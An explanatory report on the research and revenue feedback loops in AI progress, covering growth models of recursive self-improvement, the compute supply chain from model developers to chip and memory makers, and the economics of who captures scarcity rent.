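# Feedback loops in AI progress and who profits from them: chips, data, infrastructure and model developers

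## The two feedback loops and the firms that supply them

Artificial intelligence improves partly through its own use. Companies that train leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models to do some of the research for the next ones. Economists call this the core feedback loop, referred to here as the research loop. The same companies sell access to their models and spend the proceeds on chips, data and staff to build better models to sell. This is the economic feedback loop, or revenue loop.

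Both loops need compute, meaning the calculations that AI chips perform and, by extension, the chips themselves. Most model developers get their compute from other firms, which buy from their own suppliers. The money customers pay for AI therefore reaches many firms, from a cloud company in Seattle to a memory maker in South Korea.

### How the research loop works

OpenAI gave a small example in July 2026, when it released the GPT-5.6 family of models. The flagship, Sol, had helped to train the cheapest, Luna. Developers first pre-train a model on a mass of text, so that it learns general patterns, and then post-train it to teach it particular skills and behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher asked Sol to do Luna's post-training with a short and rather vague prompt. Sol had to find suitable training settings,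 pick the chips, launch the training script and check that the run was working. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model. Even so, he estimated that the job would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two more weeks.

So Sol saved labour but did not invent a method, and Luna was a weaker model in the same family, not Sol's successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The loop closes only when a model helps build a stronger one, and that happens in less conspicuous daily work. According to OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's researchers used Sol to diagnose failures, tune training systems, run experiments and interpret the results. Two months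 later OpenAI had a stronger flagship, GPT-6 Astra, though the timing alone does not show how much Sol contributed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the loop into two steps. First, human researchers and AI together raise algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure in their paper, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026. Second, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next model is, and a more capable model can do more of the research.

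People are still part of the feedback loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude, the company's model, matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing what to aim for.

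### How the revenue loop works

Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, describes the revenue loop in *The Work Now Within Reach*. In her account, better models open up new work, cheaper compute makes that work affordable, and revenue from growing use pays for the next round of research and infrastructure. She gives no figure for how much capability a dollar of revenue buys.

Lovable, one of OpenAI's customers, illustrates the links. It sells a service that builds apps from plain-language requests, using GPT-5.6 among other models. Its co-founder Fabian Hedin reported in OpenAI's announcement that the new model needed roughly 25% fewer steps and got stuck less often. If more users end up with a working app, more of them keep paying Lovable, and Lovable buys more from OpenAI, which can then rent more chips. But a model that takes fewer steps also gives OpenAI less to bill for on each app, so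 OpenAI's revenue rises only if the number of apps grows faster than the bill for each one shrinks.

The money comes from investors and lenders as well as customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Investors and lenders advance part of such sums because they expect customers to pay later, so the revenue loop depends partly on forecasts.

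The two loops also reinforce each other. Sol helped improve the software OpenAI uses to serve its customers, and Friar reports that the cost of serving them fell by 20%. By lowering that cost, the model's research help left more money for the next model.

### Where the idea came from, and what to call it

The research loop is an old idea. Good (1965), a British mathematician, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdid people at every such activity could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation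 by AI would make economic growth accelerate. They distinguished a case in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at any given date from one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, which centres on compute, was an early formal model of how fast AI might take off. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on both the 2017 and 2023 work, see a gap in Good's argument because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may run short of something other than intelligence.

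The terms for these feedback loops are not settled. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected terms from 28 publications and found that most never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" did, but people use it in several ways. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI models are, note that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. The Luna episode qualifies under that definition. Others reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make the growth rate keep rising. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and writes that the company has not reached that point.

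The phrase appears below only where a source uses it. The more important term is self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps getting faster even if no outside input, such as human staff, grows. Once the revenue loop is included, chips bought with AI revenue no longer count as an outside input. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a laboratory's progress to speed up.

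### Three uses of compute

Developers divide their compute among training, experiments and inference. Training here means the final run that produces a released model. Experiments cover everything before that run: trial runs at various scales, tests of ideas, most of which fail, the generation of artificial training data, and models the developer never releases. Inference means running a finished model to answer a request.

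Experiments take far more compute than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only about 10% of it went on final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate shares of about 23% and 12% respectively. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but the companies differ a good deal in size, country and business model. If the pattern is general, most research compute spending goes on finding out what works, and a rival that can learn this from others may avoid part of the expense.

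Inference is part of both loops because it earns revenue when customers use a model and supports research when the developer's own coding agents use it. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, though OpenAI did not state the starting share. Epoch AI finds that about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to inference. Because a chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, a developer that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers today and improving the model it will sell them next year. The two loops therefore compete for chips even as they support each other.

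### One dollar on its way up the supply chain

When a customer pays OpenAI a dollar, some of it covers salaries and other running costs. Much of the rest goes to a cloud company, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among their cloud providers. These firms sell time on the chips in their data centres.

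The data-centre owner needs electricity, equipment to deliver it, and cooling. Constellation Energy sells electricity, much of it from nuclear plants. GE Vernova sells gas turbines and grid equipment, and Vertiv sells cooling systems and the equipment that distributes power inside the building.

The owner's other major expense is chips, mainly from NVIDIA, with AMD as a smaller rival. NVIDIA sells processors wired together in racks, along with networking equipment and CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on its chips. It designs the processors but has other firms make them. In its annual report of February 2026, NVIDIA names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, to assemble and test the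 finished product. The most important memory for AI is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly.

Foundries and memory makers spend heavily on machines. ASML, a Dutch firm, sells lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. Applied Materials, an American firm, sells machines that lay down and etch the thin layers of material in a chip.

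By the time a customer pays, the cloud company has already bought its chips and the foundry has bought its machines. The payment goes toward that earlier spending, and companies place new orders because they expect more payments. Suppliers far up the chain can therefore prosper for some years even if customers never pay enough to justify the orders. These suppliers also have other buyers, as Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading model developers.

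Some of the money passes through fewer firms. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), divides the business into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix specialise in compute, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon work in most or all of the layers. Google, for example, sells access to its Gemini model, which it trained itself, and it also designed many of the chips and owns the data centre, though it still needs a foundry and a memory maker. OpenAI is moving towards using its own chips too. Friar writes that it plans to begin installing Jalapeño, its first in-house inference chip, by the end of 2026, alongside processors from NVIDIA and AMD.

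Data suppliers sit outside this chain and sell directly to model developers. Surge AI and Mercor recruit people, many of them specialists, to write and grade training examples, and Reddit licenses its users' posts. Other firms sell training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring where a model learns by trial and error. Developers also get a lot of data without buying it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on public web pages and data its users provide, as well as material from partners and human trainers.

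Software-tool firms such as Cursor, which sells an editor for programmers, and Lovable buy access to models and resell it to customers inside a product. They take their share of each customer's payment before the model developer gets any.

### Revenue, profit, scarcity rent and share price

A firm can receive a large share of the dollar without gaining much. Suppose a memory maker earns $100 in revenue from a stack of HBM. Materials, wages and wear on the factory cost $60, leaving a $40 profit. If the owners would keep the factory going, and replace it when it wore out, for a profit of $15, the other $25 is scarcity rent. This is profit above what is needed to keep a supplier in business, and buyers pay it because supply cannot grow fast enough to meet demand. Once rivals open new factories, the price drops towards $75 and the rent disappears, even if the maker sells more stacks than before.

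Company accounts show profit but do not separate out the rent. They report a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, and an operating margin, the share left after all running costs but before interest and tax. A high margin may reflect a shortage, but it may also reflect a better product or customers who would find it costly to switch, and those advantages can outlast a shortage. Rent can also move along the supply chain. NVIDIA tells its shareholders that in periods of growth it may pay premiums or deposits to secure parts, and such premiums shift some of its gain to its suppliers.

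A share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future, so it can fall on the day a company reports record earnings if investors had hoped for more. Someone who buys the share at a price that already includes years of expected scarcity rent may gain nothing when the company earns that rent.

The supply chain shows which firms the money passes through but not who keeps the gains, which could be model developers, makers of scarce hardware, holders of data, or users who get more for less. The strength of the two loops depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of that research, and whether it earns enough to pay for the chips. It is also unclear whether the loops can last if power or factory space runs short or investors lose patience.

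## When the loop speeds up by itself and when it fades

Most feedback loops do not keep speeding up. A factory that spends its profits on machines produces more and can then buy more machines, but each new machine adds less to output than the one before. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that this loop between capital and output allows steady growth but nothing faster. AI would differ only if each round of improvement contributed enough to make the next one larger. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much it must contribute by building a model of AI research one piece at a time.

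### Research without AI

They begin with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Applied to AI, his alternative is:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

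A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers improve efficiency only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β were zero, a constant staff would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year, but with β above zero, that percentage shrinks each year.

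Steady efficiency growth therefore needs growing research labour. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, research labour has to grow by 4% a year for efficiency to grow by 3%. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth.

The exponent 1 − β is an elasticity. It gives the percentage change in the rate of improvement caused by a 1% change in past progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while output per researcher fell. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, came to require more than 18 times as many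 researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, Davidson and colleagues report that returns to research have diminished much less in computer hardware than in other sectors.

### Putting AI into the research

Cunningham and colleagues then add the research loop. Its strength is the product of two elasticities: how much capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and how much the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. They multiply the two because, in this loop, efficiency affects the rate of improvement through capability.

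With human staff and compute constant, progress accelerates by itself when:

past-progress elasticity + research-loop product > 1

The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is the rate of improvement divided by the current level. If efficiency rises by 1% and the rate of improvement also rises by 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage pace, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage pace keeps rising, and below 1 it keeps falling. The past-progress elasticity is lower because ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to be larger to compensate.

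Suppose the past-progress elasticity is 0.2 and the research-loop product is 0.6. Without AI, the sum of the two would be 0.2, and each doubling of efficiency would take 74% longer than the one before. With AI, the sum is 0.8, and each doubling takes only 15% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes four years. The growth rate still falls in this example, even though AI has made research much faster.

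If the sum were 1.2, each doubling would take 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, the equation would produce infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, reaching what mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Such a model can still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit slows it, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of an animal population.

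The actual elasticities are uncertain, though a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's research loop below the threshold.

### Adding the revenue loop

So far compute and data have stayed constant. In the fuller model, higher capability raises economic output, which pays for more of both. Output can mean an economy's GDP or a firm's revenue. Because AI developers get much of their money from investors, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest treating output as a developer's budget, including the extra funding a better model attracts.

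The fuller condition uses six elasticities. The values below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Symbol | Effect of a 1% rise in... | on... | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | algorithmic efficiency (past progress) | the rate of improvement | 0.2 |
| r | capability | the rate of improvement | 0.6 |
| c | algorithmic efficiency | capability | 1 |
| y | capability | output or revenue | 0.4 |
| t | training compute and data together | capability | 0.3 |
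| e | experimental and inference compute together | the rate of improvement | 0.4 |

Inference compute here means the compute that runs AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself when:

(r × c) / (1 − p) + y × t + (c × y × e) / (1 − p) > 1

Suppose capability grows by 1% a month. The growth can sustain itself if that 1% leads to at least another 1%.

Part of it comes back through the research loop. Growing capability adds 0.6% a month to the rate of improvement, and efficiency adds another 0.2% for every 1% it grows. Efficiency can then grow steadily by 0.75% a month, since 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. Capability grows by the same percentage, so the research loop returns 0.75%, which is the 0.6/0.8 in the formula. That ratio is less than 1, so with the research loop alone, progress fades, as before.

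Meanwhile, revenue grows by 0.4% a month, and the stocks of compute and data grow with it. More training compute and data raise capability directly, by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12%. More compute for experiments and AI researchers raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16%, or 0.20% once the effect of past progress is included. The total is 0.75 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 1.07, which is above 1, so the two loops accelerate together even though each would die out alone.

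The margin is thin, because if a 1% rise in capability brought in 0.3% more revenue instead of 0.4%, the total would be 0.99 and progress would fade. How firms and customers divide the value therefore affects the speed of the loop as well as the profits. A model developer that always keeps the same fraction of the value its models create has the same elasticity, y, whether that fraction is large or small. But if competition forces it to pass on a growing fraction to users as its models improve, y falls.

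Chip prices matter for a similar reason. The formula assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more spending on new compute and data, and that this spending buys 1% more of them. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a single firm and assume that the firm's purchases do not move prices much. If chips are scarce and suppliers raise their prices, some of the extra revenue goes to them as scarcity rent. If 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more compute and data, the two revenue terms would halve and the total would drop to 0.91. The rent would help the loop only later, if suppliers spent it on new factories.

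For simplicity, the formula also assumes that the past-progress elasticity is below 1, and that so is y × t, the strength of the loop in which revenue from better models pays for more training compute and data. If y × t exceeded 1, progress would accelerate through these purchases alone, even if AI did not help with research. The formula also does not include timing. A software improvement can reach the next model in weeks, while new revenue may not add compute until a data centre is built. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower.

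### When the rest of the economy joins in

AI can also speed up chip research, which makes compute cheaper, and work in other industries, which makes the economy richer. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these links as a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Growth in this network follows the same general rule as in Cunningham and colleagues' model and becomes explosive when the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns.

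In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI carries out all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't predict when the six years might begin.

In a version of the model where AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches just 13%. At 8%, the long-run growth rate has already doubled. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

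Such low thresholds depend on the assumption that enough automated work can always make up for a shortage of human work. The 13% and six-year figures both rest on this assumption, which Davidson and colleagues consider unrealistic. If some tasks remain human and the rest depend on them, each additional AI worker raises output by less, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Even then, an economy only slightly above the threshold might need many decades to reach the singularity.

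The six-year figure assumes that nothing obstructs the feedback, so it is a poor guide to dates. The ranking of sectors is more informative because it suggests that chips deserve as much attention as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar view by judgement. It puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50%, against about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for the production of more chips.

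### Why full automation may not be enough

Jones's equation shows where Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can fail. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research labour is then the available compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A, so every gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. Ord substitutes this into the equation and finds that the rate of improvement depends on A^(1 + λ − β). Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and growth slows.

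Efficiency in this calculation means how little it costs to run an AI researcher. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

However, even a favourable λ may overstate how fast progress can go. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard equation allows arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. He imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one round of improvements before starting the next. AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need some way to avoid repeating each other's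 work.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done at once. Better tools for coordination and simulation raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Researchers have barely begun to measure how fast the ceiling rises, and they can't infer it from past growth in algorithmic efficiency, because a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

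Progress can also accelerate before automation is complete. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a case where AI never takes over every research task, though the share left to people can shrink towards zero. He objects to counting all researchers in the same unit, because it implies that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Many weak AI researchers may likewise be unable to replace a capable one.

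He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute. In the strictest case, no task can replace another. If AI can do half the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, and total output can at most double. Output can rise at most tenfold if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and a hundredfold if it can do 99%. To reach these limits, AI has to do its own share of the work on a fixed stock of chips, which requires ever greater efficiency.

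An explosion requires AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to grow fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of research. Rapid gains in efficiency cannot compensate for tasks that AI still cannot do, and a wider range of tasks without greater efficiency spreads the same chips more thinly. In Tadepalli's simulations, which leave out shortages of training and experimental compute, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases.

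### A reproduction number for AI progress

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a similar question about a small gain in AI's research ability. His reproduction number is:

realised feedback gain / rate at which research gets harder

The realised gain is how much a better model could help the next round of research, multiplied by the fraction of that help that reaches a finished model after testing, review and training. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the realised gain is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

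Burtsev notes that his threshold is closely related to one that Cunningham and colleagues derived independently. In the worked example, the research loop has a gain of 0.6, and the growing difficulty of research is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives the same reproduction number, 0.75.

Burtsev's version makes it easier to distinguish fast progress from self-sustaining progress. At least in his basic model, more money, chips or staff can speed up research without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory's reproduction number may also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the extra growth is slight at first. Rapid benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence for or against self-sustaining progress. Burtsev would instead measure, over several generations of models, how much each one helps in developing the next and how much harder the work has become.

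Several laboratories can also pass the threshold of 1 together when none would alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and what each learns from the other adds 0.4, their joint number is 1.1. Published methods, shared tools and staff who change employers all increase what laboratories learn from each other, so estimates based on a single company could miss an acceleration across the industry.

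### How long an acceleration lasts

When the reproduction number is above 1, the speed of the acceleration also depends on how long an improvement takes to lead to a better research tool. With a reproduction number of 2 and a development cycle of six months, the effect of a small gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers a company adds.

Ord recalls a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. If they took two years to double computing speed, they would then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years, but only because the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero. If a cycle can never take less than, say, a week, no such singularity is possible, however large the improvement in each cycle.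 Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Ord regards as the normal outcome for an explosive loop with a minimum cycle time.

The elasticities may also change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that meeting their condition today does not mean meeting it next year. A shortage of any input that AI must be combined with, such as human judgement, experimental compute or good data, makes further gains in capability less useful to research. If r falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in the worked example, the research loop returns 0.625 instead of 0.75, the total drops from 1.07 to 0.945, and the acceleration ends even though AI is more capable than when it began. Uneven progress across the parts of AI training could also produce temporary growth spurts.

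The feedback can also strengthen over time. Cunningham and colleagues think increases in capability have probably been adding more and more to research, with the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helping researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An estimate below the threshold therefore applies only to the period it covers.

In Burtsev's simulations, even a temporary acceleration can greatly shorten the time between artificial general intelligence (roughly, broad competence across important tasks) and a much higher level that he calls superintelligence. With no feedback, the interval is 72 years. Feedback that never reaches the threshold cuts it to about 53. With somewhat stronger feedback, the reproduction number rises above 1 for a while and falls back well before general intelligence arrives, but the interval still shrinks to about 12 years. In the strongest case, it is less than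 six months. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate different outcomes, so these figures are not forecasts.

In all of these runs, research becomes harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, and the reproduction number eventually drops below 1. A new architecture or training method could raise that limit and set off another acceleration, which would last until researchers had used up the easier improvements it offered.

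## What decides which supplier keeps the gains

Faster AI progress, even if temporary, raises demand for everything AI uses, from memory chips to electricity. Some suppliers can then charge far more, while others only sell more at the same price. The difference depends on how easily buyers can replace the input, how fast its supply can grow, how few firms sell it, and who owns the other assets needed to bring the product to market. These ideas are much older than AI, and the standard examples are plasterers and medical scanners.

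### How much a scarce input can cost

*Principles of Economics* (Marshall, 1890) describes a hypothetical strike by plasterers. Builders finish fewer houses, so buyers bid up the price of each one, while bricks and carpentry cost no more. The most a builder will pay for plastering is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else. The strike raises that maximum, and any plasterers still working can charge all of it. A memory maker can likewise charge the most a buyer will pay when AI processors are ready and only the memory is missing.

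Marshall gave four conditions for a steep rise in an input's price. Economists call them the Hicks–Marshall rules, because Hicks, in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book on wages, and its appendix, examined the mathematics behind them. A supplier can raise its price without losing many sales when:

- Buyers have no good substitute. A processor designed around high-bandwidth memory cannot run on ordinary memory instead.
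- Customers will pay more for the final product. A company whose programmers depend on a coding agent will probably keep it after a price rise.
- The input is a small part of the total cost. If cooling makes up 4% of the cost of a data centre, a 50% rise in its price adds only 2%.
- Suppliers of the other inputs have nowhere better to sell. The owner of a building designed for AI chips may accept a lower rent when chips are short, which leaves the tenant more to spend on chips.

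Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, combines the first three rules in one formula, for the case where the prices of the other inputs stay fixed:

% fall in demand for an input when its price rises by 1% = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the input's share of total cost, σ is the elasticity of substitution between it and the other inputs, and η is the percentage fall in sales of the final product when its price rises by 1%. The first term measures purchases lost because manufacturers switch to other inputs, and the second measures those lost because the final product sells less.

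Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is 0.2 and η, the elasticity of demand for the final product, is 1.5. A supplier with a 10% share of the cost loses 0.33% of its sales for each 1% it adds to its price, and one with a 50% share loses 0.85%, so the smaller share is safer. Hicks found that this rule reverses when σ is larger than η. If σ is 2 and η is 0.5, the supplier with the 10% share loses 1.85% and the one with the 50% share loses 1.25%, so a small share does not protect a supplier whose part engineers can easily replace.

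In *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, Chirinko and Mallick (2006) found a mistake in Hicks's derivation. With the mistake corrected, the rule about substitutes no longer holds in general, though it still holds in Angrist's simpler case.

### How fast supply grows and how few firms sell

Marshall warned that his example of the plasterers describes a short period. Given time, more people learn to plaster and the price of plastering falls. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a chip shortage can last much longer than a strike.

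Even a monopolist may struggle to keep its price high if its product is durable. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this argument, from the economist Ronald Coase, to AI chips. A chip lasts for years, so a buyer who expects a lower price next year can put off buying. If buyers lose little by waiting, the seller has to charge close to its costs from the start. During a shortage, a developer that waits for chips loses customers to its rivals, so the seller can keep its price high. The paper predicts that chip makers' margins will shrink once supply catches up and the market for used chips grows.

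A single seller can prolong a shortage by expanding slowly. Many small sellers can all earn scarcity rent for a while, but none of them can prolong the shortage this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) ranks companies by who supplies whom and places TSMC near the top, along with Broadcom, the chip company Groq and smaller cloud companies such as Crusoe. The ranking is skewed because its public data was gathered by starting with large model providers. Being far up the chain also doesn't make a firm hard to replace. A developer can move from Crusoe to another cloud company far more easily than NVIDIA can move its most advanced chips away from TSMC.

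Two monopolists in the same chain can also charge customers more, yet earn less, than a single firm that owned both businesses, as the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot showed. Suppose an AI service costs nothing to provide, and customers would take 12 units if it were free and one fewer for every dollar of its price. A firm that owned both the chips and the model would charge $6, sell six units and earn $36. If one firm owns the chips and another the model, each does best by charging $4 when the other does the same. Customers then pay $8 and buy four units, and the two firms together earn only $32. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, doubts that this matters much in practice, because markets seldom stay stable long enough for firms to find such prices. Still, the potential for higher joint profits gives a chip owner and a model developer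 a reason to merge or to enter each other's business.

When several firms compete at one stage of the supply chain, they may keep none of the gains from a cost saving. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that supplies an AI model to two rival firms, which adapt it for their own customers. As compute gets cheaper, the provider and the final customers gain, but the two rivals' profits may fall. Cheaper compute makes it easier for the rivals to improve their products, and the added competition may cost them more than they save.

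### Who owns the rest of the business

The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build up cross-sections of the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It had lost the lead within six years and left the business by the eighth. According to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, the scanner was far more complex than the equipment hospitals were used to, and EMI could not provide the training and servicing it required. Rivals could also take a scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, took over the market. The failing scanner business led to EMI's takeover in 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

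Teece uses such cases to ask how easily rivals can copy an invention, given the technology and the law, and who owns the complementary assets needed to make money from it, such as factories, sales channels and repair services. The inventor can hire generic assets from many suppliers on good terms, but few firms have assets specialised to the invention, and newcomers need time and money to build them. When an invention is easy to copy and existing firms have a complete monopoly on the specialised assets, those firms could conceivably take all the profit. An inventor with strong protection against copying is much safer, because it has time to build or buy the assets it lacks.

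*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applies these two questions to generative AI. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work, Azoulay expects dominant firms to keep control of critical infrastructure even if free models spread. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that customers find it harder to leave a cloud company than a model developer. Moving a large company's data to another cloud is slow and expensive, its systems have been built around the old one for years, and government work requires security approvals that take years to get. Changing the model may only require sending requests to a different address. This argument depends on rival models being about equally good. A developer with a clearly better model that others cannot copy is in a stronger position than EMI was.

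In a later paper, Teece argued that inventors of very general technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value, because their inventions are useful in so many industries and depend on so many other firms' improvements. He thought AI might become such a technology.

### How substitution affects both the loop and the pay

The elasticity of substitution also helps decide whether the research loop can keep going on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of compute for experiments and labour, meaning the work of human or AI researchers. They assume that σ between the two is constant. If each input earns what its last unit adds to the research, as in a competitive market, their model implies:

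compute's share / labour's share = k × (compute / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The constant k is 1 if the two shares start out equal and the formula measures each input relative to its starting amount. If research labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, compute / labour falls to 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio of compute's share to labour's becomes 10, so compute earns $10 for every $1 labour earns, or about 91% of the total. At σ = 1, the exponent is zero and the shares stay equal. At σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, the ratio is about 0.32, and compute's share falls to about 24%.

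The same model gives the amount of research and the total pay, if a unit of research effort keeps its value. Every starting amount in the table is 1.

| σ | Research effort | Compute's share | Total pay to compute | Total pay to labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 91% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 24% | 2.1 | 6.6 |

At σ = 0.5, the additional researchers mostly wait for the same chips. Ten times as many researchers split a third of the original total pay, because an extra researcher adds little while an extra chip adds a lot. At σ = 2, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. Hicks introduced the elasticity of substitution to state the result that an input's share of income rises with its supply only if σ is above 1.

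He also showed that more of one input always raises the combined income of the others. So the owners of compute earn more in every row of the table, even where their share falls by half.

The research loop depends on σ in a similar way. At σ = 0.5, research effort in this example can never exceed twice its starting level, however many researchers join. Whitfill and Wu conclude that when σ is below 1, progress with a fixed stock of chips accelerates by itself only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, Ord's condition applies, and λ, which allows for duplicated work, has to exceed β, the growing difficulty of research. When σ is 1 and the two shares are equal, λ has to be more than twice β.

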